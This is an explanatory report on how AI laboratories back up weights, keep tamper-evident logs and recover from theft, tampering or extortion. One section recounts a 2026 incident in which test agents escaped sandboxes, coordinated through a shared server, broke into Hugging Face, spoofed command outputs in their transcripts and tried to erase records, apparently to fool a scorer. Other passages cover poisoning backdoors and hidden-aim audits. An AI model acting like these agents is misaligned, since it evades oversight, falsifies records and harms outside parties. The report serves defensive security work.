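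The laboratory should keep the few checkpoints that would save the most work if the main store failed. During the run, these are the latest ones, with their optimizer state. After the run, the most useful is probably the one from the end of the main training phase, before fine-tuning begins. If a later version is lost, the laboratory can repeat the fine-tuning from this checkpoint at a small fraction of the original cost. It can delete the optimizer state once it no longer plans to resume the main training. It can also delete most of the other checkpoints, since each is another target for thieves and would save little work.

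To retrain a model, the laboratory needs the code, the settings, the training data and the record of how engineers used them. These can't quickly replace a backup of the weights, because the laboratory would still have to pay for the training run and wait 90 days. But losing them would hurt every future model as well as the current one. They are also less immediately useful to a thief than weights, so the laboratory can more safely keep extra backups of them, although its research secrets still need protection.

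For a very dangerous model, the means to retrain might even be the only backup worth keeping. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a second copy in a vault was worth having unless theft would be more than 24 times as bad as loss. If loss means repeating a $138 million training run, the break-even point is about $3.3 billion of harm from theft. Those figures assumed a 5% yearly chance of losing the main copy. If a well-built store reduces that chance to 0.5%, the break-even point falls to about $330 million, and the theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might do far more harm than that. A laboratory could then reasonably keep no second copy of the weights and accept that it might have to repeat the training run after a fire.

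## Where should logs be kept?

At least one copy of a machine's logs has to be kept where that machine's administrators can't access it. An intruder who takes over the machine can usually change or delete its logs, and may try to do so to hide a theft. Although the laboratory can retrain a lost model, it can't recreate a lost record of who opened a file and when.

Logs also keep growing. At the pace of the run in *FlashNext-RL*, agents' text alone would add about 10 GB a day. Recording which parts of the model handled each token would raise the total to about 2.4 TB. A public service produces far more text. If each of the 1,000 running copies in our serving example wrote 10,000 tokens a second, their answers would take up about 3.5 TB a day. And many teams, from security staff to lawyers, need to read some of the logs.

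### The case for collecting logs centrally

In a central system, a small program on each machine forwards every new log entry to one store within seconds. The store converts the entries to a common format, and the security team can search them all at once.

Some attacks are visible only when logs from many machines are combined. Suppose an intruder tries a stolen password on each of 1,000 machines in an hour. Each machine records a single failed login, as it would if a user had mistyped a password. In the central store, the security team sees 1,000 failures from one address. Similarly, only combined logs would show that 50 researchers had each used their full 1 GB quota in the same month.

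In August 2024, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain and several other countries recommended collecting logs centrally in joint guidance on event logging. They were especially worried about intruders who use a network's own administrative tools instead of malicious software, because each action looks like ordinary work. The agencies also advised organisations to keep the central store in a separate part of the network, limit which accounts can change or delete entries, and use the same time format everywhere. If two machines' clocks differ by five minutes, an investigator may put events in the wrong order.

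There is less public guidance written for AI laboratories. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue has a family of controls for audit records, but none of the draft's ten groups of additions is about logging. The draft standard says that a laboratory at SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Such a laboratory would therefore take its logging rules largely from general government practice, which was not designed for millions of pages of ag
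transcripts.

### What one log database can expose

An unsecured log database can expose a lot of sensitive information. In January 2025, soon after the R1 model made the Chinese AI company DeepSeek famous, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, checked DeepSeek's defences. Within minutes they found a log database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It ran on ClickHouse, software for searching large volumes of records, and held users' chat histories, secret keys and technical details of DeepSeek's systems.

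Wiz counted more than a million lines of logs in an exposed DeepSeek database, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. Fortune (2025) reports that the database allowed full control over its operations, so an outsider could presumably have changed or deleted logs as well as read them. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but anyone else who had looked could have found it as quickly as Wiz did.

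The direct cause was a missing password, which would have been a mistake wherever the logs were kept. Central collection made it worse, because customers' conversations were stored with keys that might give access to other systems. Keys often end up in logs by accident, when a developer records a whole request with the credentials still in it. A laboratory can reduce this risk by having each machine remove anything that looks like a key or password before it forwards an entry. Such filters need few resources, but they miss secrets in unusual formats.

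A rival who read a laboratory's training logs could learn its better algorithms and avoid repeating its failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who was two years behind and caught up by reading the laboratory's research records would need only an eighth as much computing for the same performance.

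These records are also very small. At RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour, a thief could take a 10 KB settings file in 90 seconds, so egress limits are almost useless for protecting training logs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence for research ideas, which means keeping the information in fewer places and letting fewer people know all of it. Sending every team's training logs to one searchable database does the opposite.

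The two goals conflict less than they seem to, because the security team rarely needs to see research results. Each research group can keep its training logs in its own store and send the record of who opened them to the central store. For logs of model use, the full text can stay near the service while the central store receives a short entry with the time, account, tool and amount of data. If an agent's action takes up 8 KB of text and the entry is 200 bytes, the central store is forty times smaller than if it held the full text, and it contains no customer text. An analyst who needs the full text can request it, with a second person's approval.

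A central store that has only times and file names can miss warning signs that appear only in the text. Agents that pass each other notes, for example, may look like they are doing normal work. The laboratory can run its detectors where the text is stored and forward their alerts, but then someone has to maintain those detectors in every location.

### Making tampering visible

A thief could be an administrator of the central store or could steal an administrator's account, so the laboratory needs a way to show that nobody has rewritten the log.

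One method is a hash chain. A hash is a fingerprint like the one used to check a weight file for tampering, and in a chain each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Suppose the log consists of the entries 12, 7 and 25, and that a toy hash works by multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the new entry and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 0, the chain is:

- 0 × 10 + 12 = 12, so the hash is 12.
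- 12 × 10 + 7 = 127, which leaves a remainder of 30.
- 30 × 10 + 25 = 325, which leaves a remainder of 34.

If an intruder changes the 7 to an 8, the second hash becomes 31 and the third becomes 44. Every later hash is affected too, so he can't change one old entry and leave the rest alone. The toy version is easy to defeat, since changing the 7 to 104 gives the same remainder. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce 32-byte results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

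The chain alone is not enough, because an intruder who controls the whole store can change an entry and recalculate all the hashes that follow. He can also delete the last entry, and the remaining hashes, 12 and 30, will still form a valid chain.

A witness outside the laboratory's control solves both problems. The laboratory regularly sends the witness its latest hash, in this case 34, and the witness keeps it. If the first three entries no longer produce 34, the log must have changed. If the laboratory sends a hash every minute, an intruder has at most a minute to rewrite an entry before the witness holds evidence of the original. A year of these hashes takes up 17 MB. The witness learns almost nothing about the log's contents, provided each entry includes a random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the entry and checking the guess against the hash.

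The witness could be an auditor, a cloud company or even another laboratory. With several witnesses, an intruder can't succeed by corrupting just one. The witnesses have to compare what they hold from time to time, because otherwise someone who controls the log could show each of them a different version.

To confirm the first entry in a hash chain of a billion, an auditor would have to work through all the later ones, which means 32 GB of data even if the laboratory supplied only a 32-byte hash of each. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The laboratory hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, covers every entry.

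With eight entries, the tree has three levels of pairing. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the laboratory gives the auditor that entry and three hashes: one for the fourth entry, one for the first two together, and one for the last four together. The auditor combines them step by step and compares the result with the root the witness holds. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Thirty doublings turn one entry into just over a billion, so a proof for a billion-entry log needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

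If a laboratory keeps its log as a Merkle tree, an outside inspector could use a small number of hashes to check the record of one access to the weights without seeing anyone else's records. The laboratory can also prove, with a similar number of hashes, that today's log only adds to yesterday's. The method works at a large scale, since browser makers have relied for years on public Merkle trees that list websites' security certificates.

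Hash chains and Merkle trees reveal tampering but don't prevent it. If an intruder deletes the only copy of a log, the witness can prove that something is missing but can't restore it. Hash chains and Merkle trees also can't detect events that nobody recorded. An intruder who switches off logging before acting leaves a valid chain with a gap, so machines should send a short entry every few seconds, even when nothing happens, to make such gaps noticeable.

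RAND's benchmarks add measures that protect the log entries. At SL2, a laboratory keeps its logs in storage that systems can add to but not edit. At SL4, it also copies them over one-way hardware links to a separate network. Such a link can be an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder in the main network could send false entries through the link but couldn't change the stored ones. The sending machines get no confirmation that an entry arrived, so they have to number their entries. Staff who read the logs have to work on the separate network.

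A thief could disguise weights as log entries and send them out of a protected setup over a one-way link. If the logging network has weaker protection than the weights, the link's traffic has to count towards the egress limit. RAND's SL4 example limit, about 1.6 KB a second for a 1 TB model, allows four access records a second at 400 bytes each, which should be plenty for files that few people open. But the *FlashNext-RL* run produced a batch of agents' text every 22 minutes, and one batch would take 28 hours to send at that rate. A laboratory with such a limit would have to keep agents' transcripts inside the protected setup and send out only their hashes.

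### What the July 2026 records could show

An intrusion in July 2026 tested the logs of two companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. The agents ran in sandboxes isolated from each other and from the internet, but they all downloaded software from the same internal server, which ran Artifactory. They began leaving each other messages in folder names on that server. They also exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

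Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected an intrusion by combining several signals in its security data, which its monitoring system sorts with a language model. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in the logs. It switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in those logs from leaving the company. A laboratory that sends its logs to a model hosted by another company gives that company a copy of them.

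Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. The company recovered many of the details from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own logs. Finding that evidence was partly luck, since a more careful intruder might have left nothing on the machine to recover.

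Even so, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The two companies linked their cases within a day of comparing records, which neither could have done with only a central store of its own records.

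OpenAI had been collecting useful records for weeks without fully acting on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test using the Artifactory server as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the server, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They saved its storage, rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. Better storage would not have helped, because the people who had the records didn't recognise how serious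 the warnings were.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of the message board, whose roughly 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

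The transcripts also gave METR's team evidence about the agents' motive that Hugging Face lacked. Hugging Face had concluded from its records that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. After studying the agents' reasoning, METR's team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's account is closer to Hugging Face's, so the records haven't completely settled the question of motive.

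METR lists several gaps in what its team received:

- **Times.** Transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The team had to estimate them, and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Lost activity.** When a container (an agent's isolated workspace) was reset, recent parts of the transcript disappeared. Some transcripts also ended early.
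- **Other channels.** Agents sometimes exchanged files through outside services, which the copy of the message board didn't include.
- **Selection.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search later brought the total to about 1,300.

To measure the effect of these gaps, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that it had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is very good coverage for such a complicated incident, but the missing activity may not be typical, since some agents tried to trigger resets that would erase what they had recently done.

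Agents also falsified some records. A few learned to break out of their containers and replace part of the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, the command in the transcript should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. All the ones the team found were small trials, but it acknowledges that it could have missed subtler ones.

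OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only that no agent changed a transcript after the system saved it. METR found no case of that either. Agents did delete logs inside their own containers, but some realised that the real record was kept elsewhere. This is a good reason to send logs off the machine immediately.

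A hash chain would not have exposed the false outputs, because the log accurately preserved what a compromised system had reported. To detect such outputs, a laboratory has to compare records from sources that one intruder is unlikely to control at the same time, such as the transcript, a sensor on the host machine and the network traffic log. OpenAI has since begun adding host sensors and a common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems.

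Shared accounts made it harder to tell which agent had acted. Before 5 July, many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so the account name in a server record didn't identify the agent. The SL4 measures that RAND describes would not help, because a log of a shared account is ambiguous even if it is intact. An agent's log is of limited use as evidence unless the agent has its own identity.

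On 19 July, agents took control of the machines that ran Artifactory and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The tool had raised an alert two hours and forty minutes earlier. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but agents that obtained them sooner might have been able to. Credentials for a logging system should therefore never be kept in a store that the monitored systems can access.

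OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to delete entries from it. METR's team thinks it unlikely that the agents made important changes but can't rule it out. Its inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, so it didn't examine the period when tampering would have been easiest. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the server's records to a witness every hour, the team could have checked for changes.

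The inquiry also showed that keeping records is much easier than reading them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the team didn't notice for some time, and the team couldn't rule out that they had misled it deliberately. Using a model from a different developer for part of the work would have been a useful check.

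### How long to keep them

OpenAI's inquiry in late July traced the first file that agents wrote on the server to 20 April and their first request for help to 12 May. If OpenAI had kept its server records for only 30 days, the inquiry could have gone back no further than 20 June, and two-thirds of the three-month history would have been missing. The 2024 guidance warns that an organisation may need up to 18 months to discover an intrusion. A 2021 White House memorandum told US government departments to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and then in cheaper storage for another 18.

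A laboratory can easily keep 18 months of access logs, since a million entries a day at 400 bytes each come to about 220 GB. The answers from our example service would take up 1.9 PB over the same period, and nearly all of them would be from the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

The law can require companies both to keep logs and to delete them. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Companies that sign the European Commission's code for general-purpose models promise to keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. But the EU's data protection law requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for a legitimate purpose, and in many cases lets people demand its deletion. A laboratory therefore needs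 a reason for each kind of log it keeps, and regulators are unlikely to accept possible future usefulness as one.

A court can override a company's normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them, and it objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts ruled out storing their data.

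OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Its duty to save new chats ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to the other side, whose security OpenAI didn't control. Removing names does not always hide who wrote a conversation, since people describe their jobs, illnesses and families.

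Laboratories can prepare for such orders when they set up their storage. If they put conversations in a store that forbids deletion for two years, they can't delete one when a user asks. A period of a few weeks would still stop an intruder from destroying the newest records, and the laboratory could extend it for particular conversations if a court or an investigator needed them. Access logs contain much less personal information, so they can have a longer fixed period.

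A laboratory can delete conversations without breaking a hash chain if it encrypts each one under a separate key and builds the chain from the encrypted text. Destroying a conversation's key makes every copy unreadable, including those in immutable backups, but the hashes still match. The keys must be in storage that allows deletion, with few enough copies that the laboratory can find them all. Under a preservation order, the laboratory would have to stop destroying keys as well.

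## What can be recovered after a compromise?

How much a laboratory can recover after a compromise depends on whether the intruder copied, altered or destroyed data. The main US government guide to handling intrusions is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). It separates containment (stopping the intrusion from spreading), eradication (removing the intruder's tools and accounts) and recovery. It also suggests that staff consider how recoverable the damage is when they decide what to do first. By that measure, stopping a theft in progress comes before restoring a deleted file, because the laboratory may have another copy of the file.

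### After a theft

While a laboratory controls a model, it can monitor its users and shut them out. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had misused Claude, including for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because customers reach Claude through its systems. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people can run a model's weights themselves. He was talking about models with published weights, but a thief with a stolen copy would have the same freedom.

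New encryption keys help only if the thief has the file or its key, but not both:

- **He has the encrypted file without the key.** The laboratory can re-encrypt its own copies under a new key and destroy the old one. The stolen file then stays unreadable unless someone breaks the cipher. At 2 GB a second, re-encrypting our 2 TB model takes about 17 minutes.
- **He has the key without the file.** The laboratory has to re-encrypt every copy and delete the old versions before he reaches one. It can't delete an immutable backup early, so it must guard that backup more closely until the fixed period ends.
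- **He has both.** New keys protect only other models and later versions.

To find out which case applies, the security team needs a list of every copy the intruder's accounts could reach, including research versions and backups. NIST advises searching other likely targets as well as the systems known to be affected, because the intrusion may otherwise continue unnoticed elsewhere. A laboratory that never tracked its research copies can't do this search properly.

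The team also has to close the route by which the weights left. Some organisations delay containment and let an intruder continue in a decoy system so they can study the attack. NIST warns that this delay can be dangerous and recommends consulting lawyers first. Delaying is an especially bad idea if the intruder can still reach real weights. NIST also suggests authorising cloud companies to contain some attacks automatically. A laboratory that uses three clouds would have to agree in advance with each company on what that company may disconnect.

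After its weights are stolen, a laboratory can still reduce the harm. It can tell governments what the model can do and which dangerous requests it answers without its safeguards. It can warn users if the thief also took their data. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the laboratory can let software makers use it to find and fix flaws in their products before the thief exploits them. In a July letter defending open weights, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, which is at least as true after a theft. The laboratory can also keep a set of questions with the model's exact answer probabilities to help investigators recognise the stolen model if it appears in someone else's service.

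Recovery is much easier with a plan. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response plans for AI third for cost-effectiveness among the field's projects, and sharing information about incidents second for importance. The ranking of plans seems reasonable, because a plan costs little and a laboratory has no time to negotiate with governments and three cloud companies while someone is copying its weights.

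### What a laboratory must report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition's clause on model weights covers unauthorised access, changes or theft only if death or bodily injury results, according to the archived copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A quiet theft by a foreign state would probably not qualify. The 24-hour rule also applies only to incidents that meet the definition. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but by then a warning would be too late to prevent the harm.

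The law exempts incident reports from California's public records rules, though the state may share them with the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary, so outsiders may learn that a model was stolen but not which developer owned it.

Other rules are stricter in some respects. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Companies that sign the European Commission's code promise an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. RAND expects even an SL2 laboratory to report severe breaches, whether confirmed or suspected, to law enforcement. For theft, that is a better rule than California's, since governments can prepare for misuse only if they learn of the theft before anyone is hurt. At SL4, RAND adds that staff should know whom to contact outside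 the company, such as the FBI, in case a senior manager is involved.

### After tampering

A laboratory can reverse a saboteur's change if it has a known-good state, meaning a stored version with evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Seemingly normal behavior is not enough evidence, because a hidden change may have no effect until a particular phrase appears in the model's input.

Signed checkpoints provide better evidence. In a digital signature scheme, a private key creates signatures and a public key can only check them. When the run saves a checkpoint, each machine computes a hash of its own part, and a separate service signs one hash that covers all the parts. Hashing our 14 TB checkpoint takes 3.5 seconds if 2,000 machines each process 7 GB at 2 GB a second. Anyone who later changes the file would need the private key to sign the new version.

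Each signed record can also include the hashes of the previous checkpoint and of the code, settings and data that the run has used since. Together these records trace the model's lineage from the finished weights back to the start of training. If the laboratory learns that someone altered a checkpoint, it can list every checkpoint and fine-tuned version that descends from it. Without these records, staff would have to work this out from dates and file names.

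A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the service signed it. If a saboteur changes the weights in memory, the run will save the altered version and the service will sign it. Similarly, RAND points out that SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, doesn't rule out malicious source code.

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a "gold image" comparison, in which the laboratory keeps a read-only, hashed copy of all the software that protects the weights and frequently compares the programs in use with it. Staff have to correct any mismatch, whether it comes from an intrusion or a harmless mistake. RAND designed this check to prevent theft but notes that a laboratory could extend it to protect integrity more broadly. The method suits finished weights well because they never change. A model in training changes at every step, so the gold image can cover only its training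 code and settings, and the laboratory needs lineage for the rest.

Staff can also check a suspicious stretch of training by repeating it from the last trusted checkpoint. If checkpoints are saved every 13 minutes, repeating one interval on 16,000 accelerators would cost about $14,000 at the earlier price of $4 per accelerator-hour. But the result may not match exactly, because accelerators can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Staff would have to allow small differences, and a careful saboteur could try to hide a change within them.

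### Comparing copies at several sites

Several replicas can help the laboratory detect tampering. Suppose the correct file has the toy hash 34 and an altered one has 71:

| Situation | Site A | Site B | Site C | What the laboratory can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites, one altered | 34 | 71 | None | Something changed, but not where |
| Three sites, one altered | 34 | 71 | 34 | B is probably the altered copy |
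| Signing system compromised | 71 | 71 | 71 | Nothing seems wrong |

In the last row, the saboteur changed the file and signed it with the stolen private key before the laboratory sent it out. All three sites accepted the file because its signature was valid. Their agreement shows that they received the same file, but not that the file was good. The majority can also be wrong without a stolen key, if the saboteur alters two of the three copies in the same way.

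An outside witness, like the one for logs, solves this problem. If the laboratory gave the witness the hash 34 before the intrusion, staff can identify the altered copies in every row. The witness stores 32 bytes instead of 2 TB and holds nothing a thief could run. For detecting tampering, a witness is therefore a better use of resources than a third replica, though the laboratory still needs at least one intact copy to restore.

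Comparing hashes works only for files that should be identical. Rounding the weights for serving changes the hash, so each rounded version needs its own signed record.

### Changes that spread through training

A change to an early checkpoint passes into every later one, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Later training may weaken the change, but the laboratory can't count on that if the saboteur designed it to last.

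Suppose a saboteur alters our 90-day run just after day 20 and the laboratory finds out on day 80. If the laboratory has a full checkpoint from day 20, it has to repeat 60 days of training, which costs about $92 million. If it keeps immutable checkpoints for only a month, the oldest one dates from day 50 and contains the change. It would then have to repeat all 80 days, for about $123 million. One full checkpoint from every ten days of the run would take up only about 126 TB in total and would save $31 million in this case. The laboratory can delete most of these copies once it trusts the finished model.

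Poisoned training data is harder to undo. If the planted documents are scattered through the dataset, there may be no clean checkpoint to return to. A saboteur may not need many of them. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more text. This suggests that a huge dataset dilutes poison less than one might hope. But gibberish is fairly harmless, and nobody has shown that the same number would work for a frontier model or a more dangerous behaviour.

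The laboratory can use lineage to identify which models trained on a suspicious document, but staff have to examine the models themselves to find out whether the document had any effect. In 2025, researchers led by Anthropic tested how well such examination works by training a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four teams tried to find the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, failed.

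This is encouraging for a laboratory, which has all the access the successful teams had. But those teams knew there was something to find, and the aim affected many of the model's answers. A change that takes effect only when the model sees one secret phrase would leave fewer clues. Bengio and colleagues also report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

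Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences against malicious training data are not enough to stop sophisticated attackers. Their draft standard therefore requires laboratories to hold outside data in an isolated area until automated checks and human reviewers have approved it. After a serious intrusion, a laboratory should not put a suspect model back into use just because it passed a set of tests. Returning to a version from before the intrusion is safer, if one exists.

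### After destruction or extortion

If an intruder deletes or encrypts the main store, the laboratory can restore it from a backup that the intruder couldn't reach. NIST advises checking backups for damage and signs of compromise before using them, and fixing the cause of the intrusion before putting restored systems back into service. Without these steps, the intruder may regain access through the restored systems.

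NIST says that essential services should return in "the appropriate order" without naming one for AI laboratories. The dependencies between systems suggest the following:

1. **Identity service.** No other system can safely accept requests until it knows who is making them.
2. **Key management system.** It needs the identity service to check requests, and the encrypted backups are useless without it.
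3. **Logs.** The laboratory needs to record who opens the weights from the first request onwards. It should also copy the old logs before anyone wipes the damaged machines.
4. **Weights and checkpoints.** If staff restored these earlier, they might decrypt them on a network that the intruder still controls.

The first two recovery steps, restoring the identity service and restoring the key management system, can block each other. If the key management system needs the identity service to start, and also holds the only key to the identity service's encrypted disks, neither can start. The laboratory has to keep one starting key offline and practise using it.

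Suppose the identity service takes 12 hours to rebuild, the keys and logs take 6 hours each, and fetching a 14 TB checkpoint at 10 gigabits a second takes another 3 hours. Done in sequence, the four steps take 27 hours and cost about $1.7 million in idle accelerators. Because 24 of those hours pass before the download starts, practising the first three steps would help more than a faster link to the backup, which could save at most 3 hours.

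Recovery could take far longer after an attack by a capable state. NIST says that a laboratory may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system when a sophisticated intruder's methods remain partly unknown. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 16,000 accelerators would cost $480 million, more than three times as much as the training run, and might take months to arrive. RAND describes accelerators and network cards as a particularly large gap in hardware auditing, so the laboratory may struggle to show that the old ones are safe to keep.

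An extortionist may threaten to keep the data unavailable, to publish it, or both. A tested backup deals with the first threat. Paying him not to publish buys only a promise, because he can't prove that he has deleted every copy. He could also claim to have altered an old checkpoint without saying which one. Even if the claim is false, it could force a laboratory without signed checkpoints to distrust all its recent models. A laboratory with hashes held by a witness could check its files within hours.

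### One intrusion in two designs

Suppose an intruder controls an administrator's account for 30 days. He tries to copy the 2 TB model, alters one stored version and then deletes everything he can reach.

In the central design, the laboratory has one main store with a 10-gigabit connection and an offline backup. In the distributed design, it has three isolated enclaves in different buildings, each with a full copy of the weights and its own accounts and keys. The enclaves' cables can carry out a combined total of at most 5% of the model's size per year, or about 33 GB from each enclave. The intruder gets into one enclave.

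| | One central store | Three isolated enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | One team can search all the logs at once | Each enclave's logs show only part of the picture, but a daily comparison of hashes reveals the altered file |
| Containment | Disconnecting the store stops all work that needs the weights | Staff disconnect one enclave and check the other two |
| Time to resume | At least 27 hours, plus the time to find the cause | Possibly hours at two-thirds capacity, and longer for the third enclave |
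| Certainty about theft | The thief could have taken everything in 27 minutes | At most 2.7 GB left through the cables |

The central store makes a compromise easier to detect, because the lab can more easily follow NIST's advice to send logs constantly to a small number of servers. With separate enclaves, the limits on outgoing data would keep full transcripts inside, and an investigator might have to visit all three buildings to read them.

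The enclaves make containment and recovery easier. The laboratory can keep working in two of them while it investigates the third, provided the intruder didn't use a flaw that all three share. If it has to replace hardware, it may need to replace only a third of it. But the limits on outgoing data are too low for a large public service, so a laboratory that mainly sells access to its model can't use the enclaves to keep its customers online.

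The two designs differ most in how certain the laboratory can be about what the intruder took. The 2.7 GB is about half a percent of the model, even if he first rounded the weights to 4 bits. The laboratory can rely on this figure even if he deleted every log, as long as nobody carried a drive out of the building. In the central design, it would have to assume that he took the whole model unless it had traffic records he couldn't alter. However, this advantage comes from the cables' limited capacity, so a single store with the same cables would give the laboratory similar certainty.

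Separate accounts may also slow an intruder less than they used to. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with three separate systems for managing accounts. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra gained administrator-level credentials in the research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

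The test favoured the attacker because nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alerts, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error let the models skip part of the intended route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into every hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The simulated domains were also reachable over a network, unlike enclaves that exchange data on guarded drives. Still, if an attack can take 15 hours, a laboratory that compares its copies once a week may not notice tampering until days after the intruder has finished.
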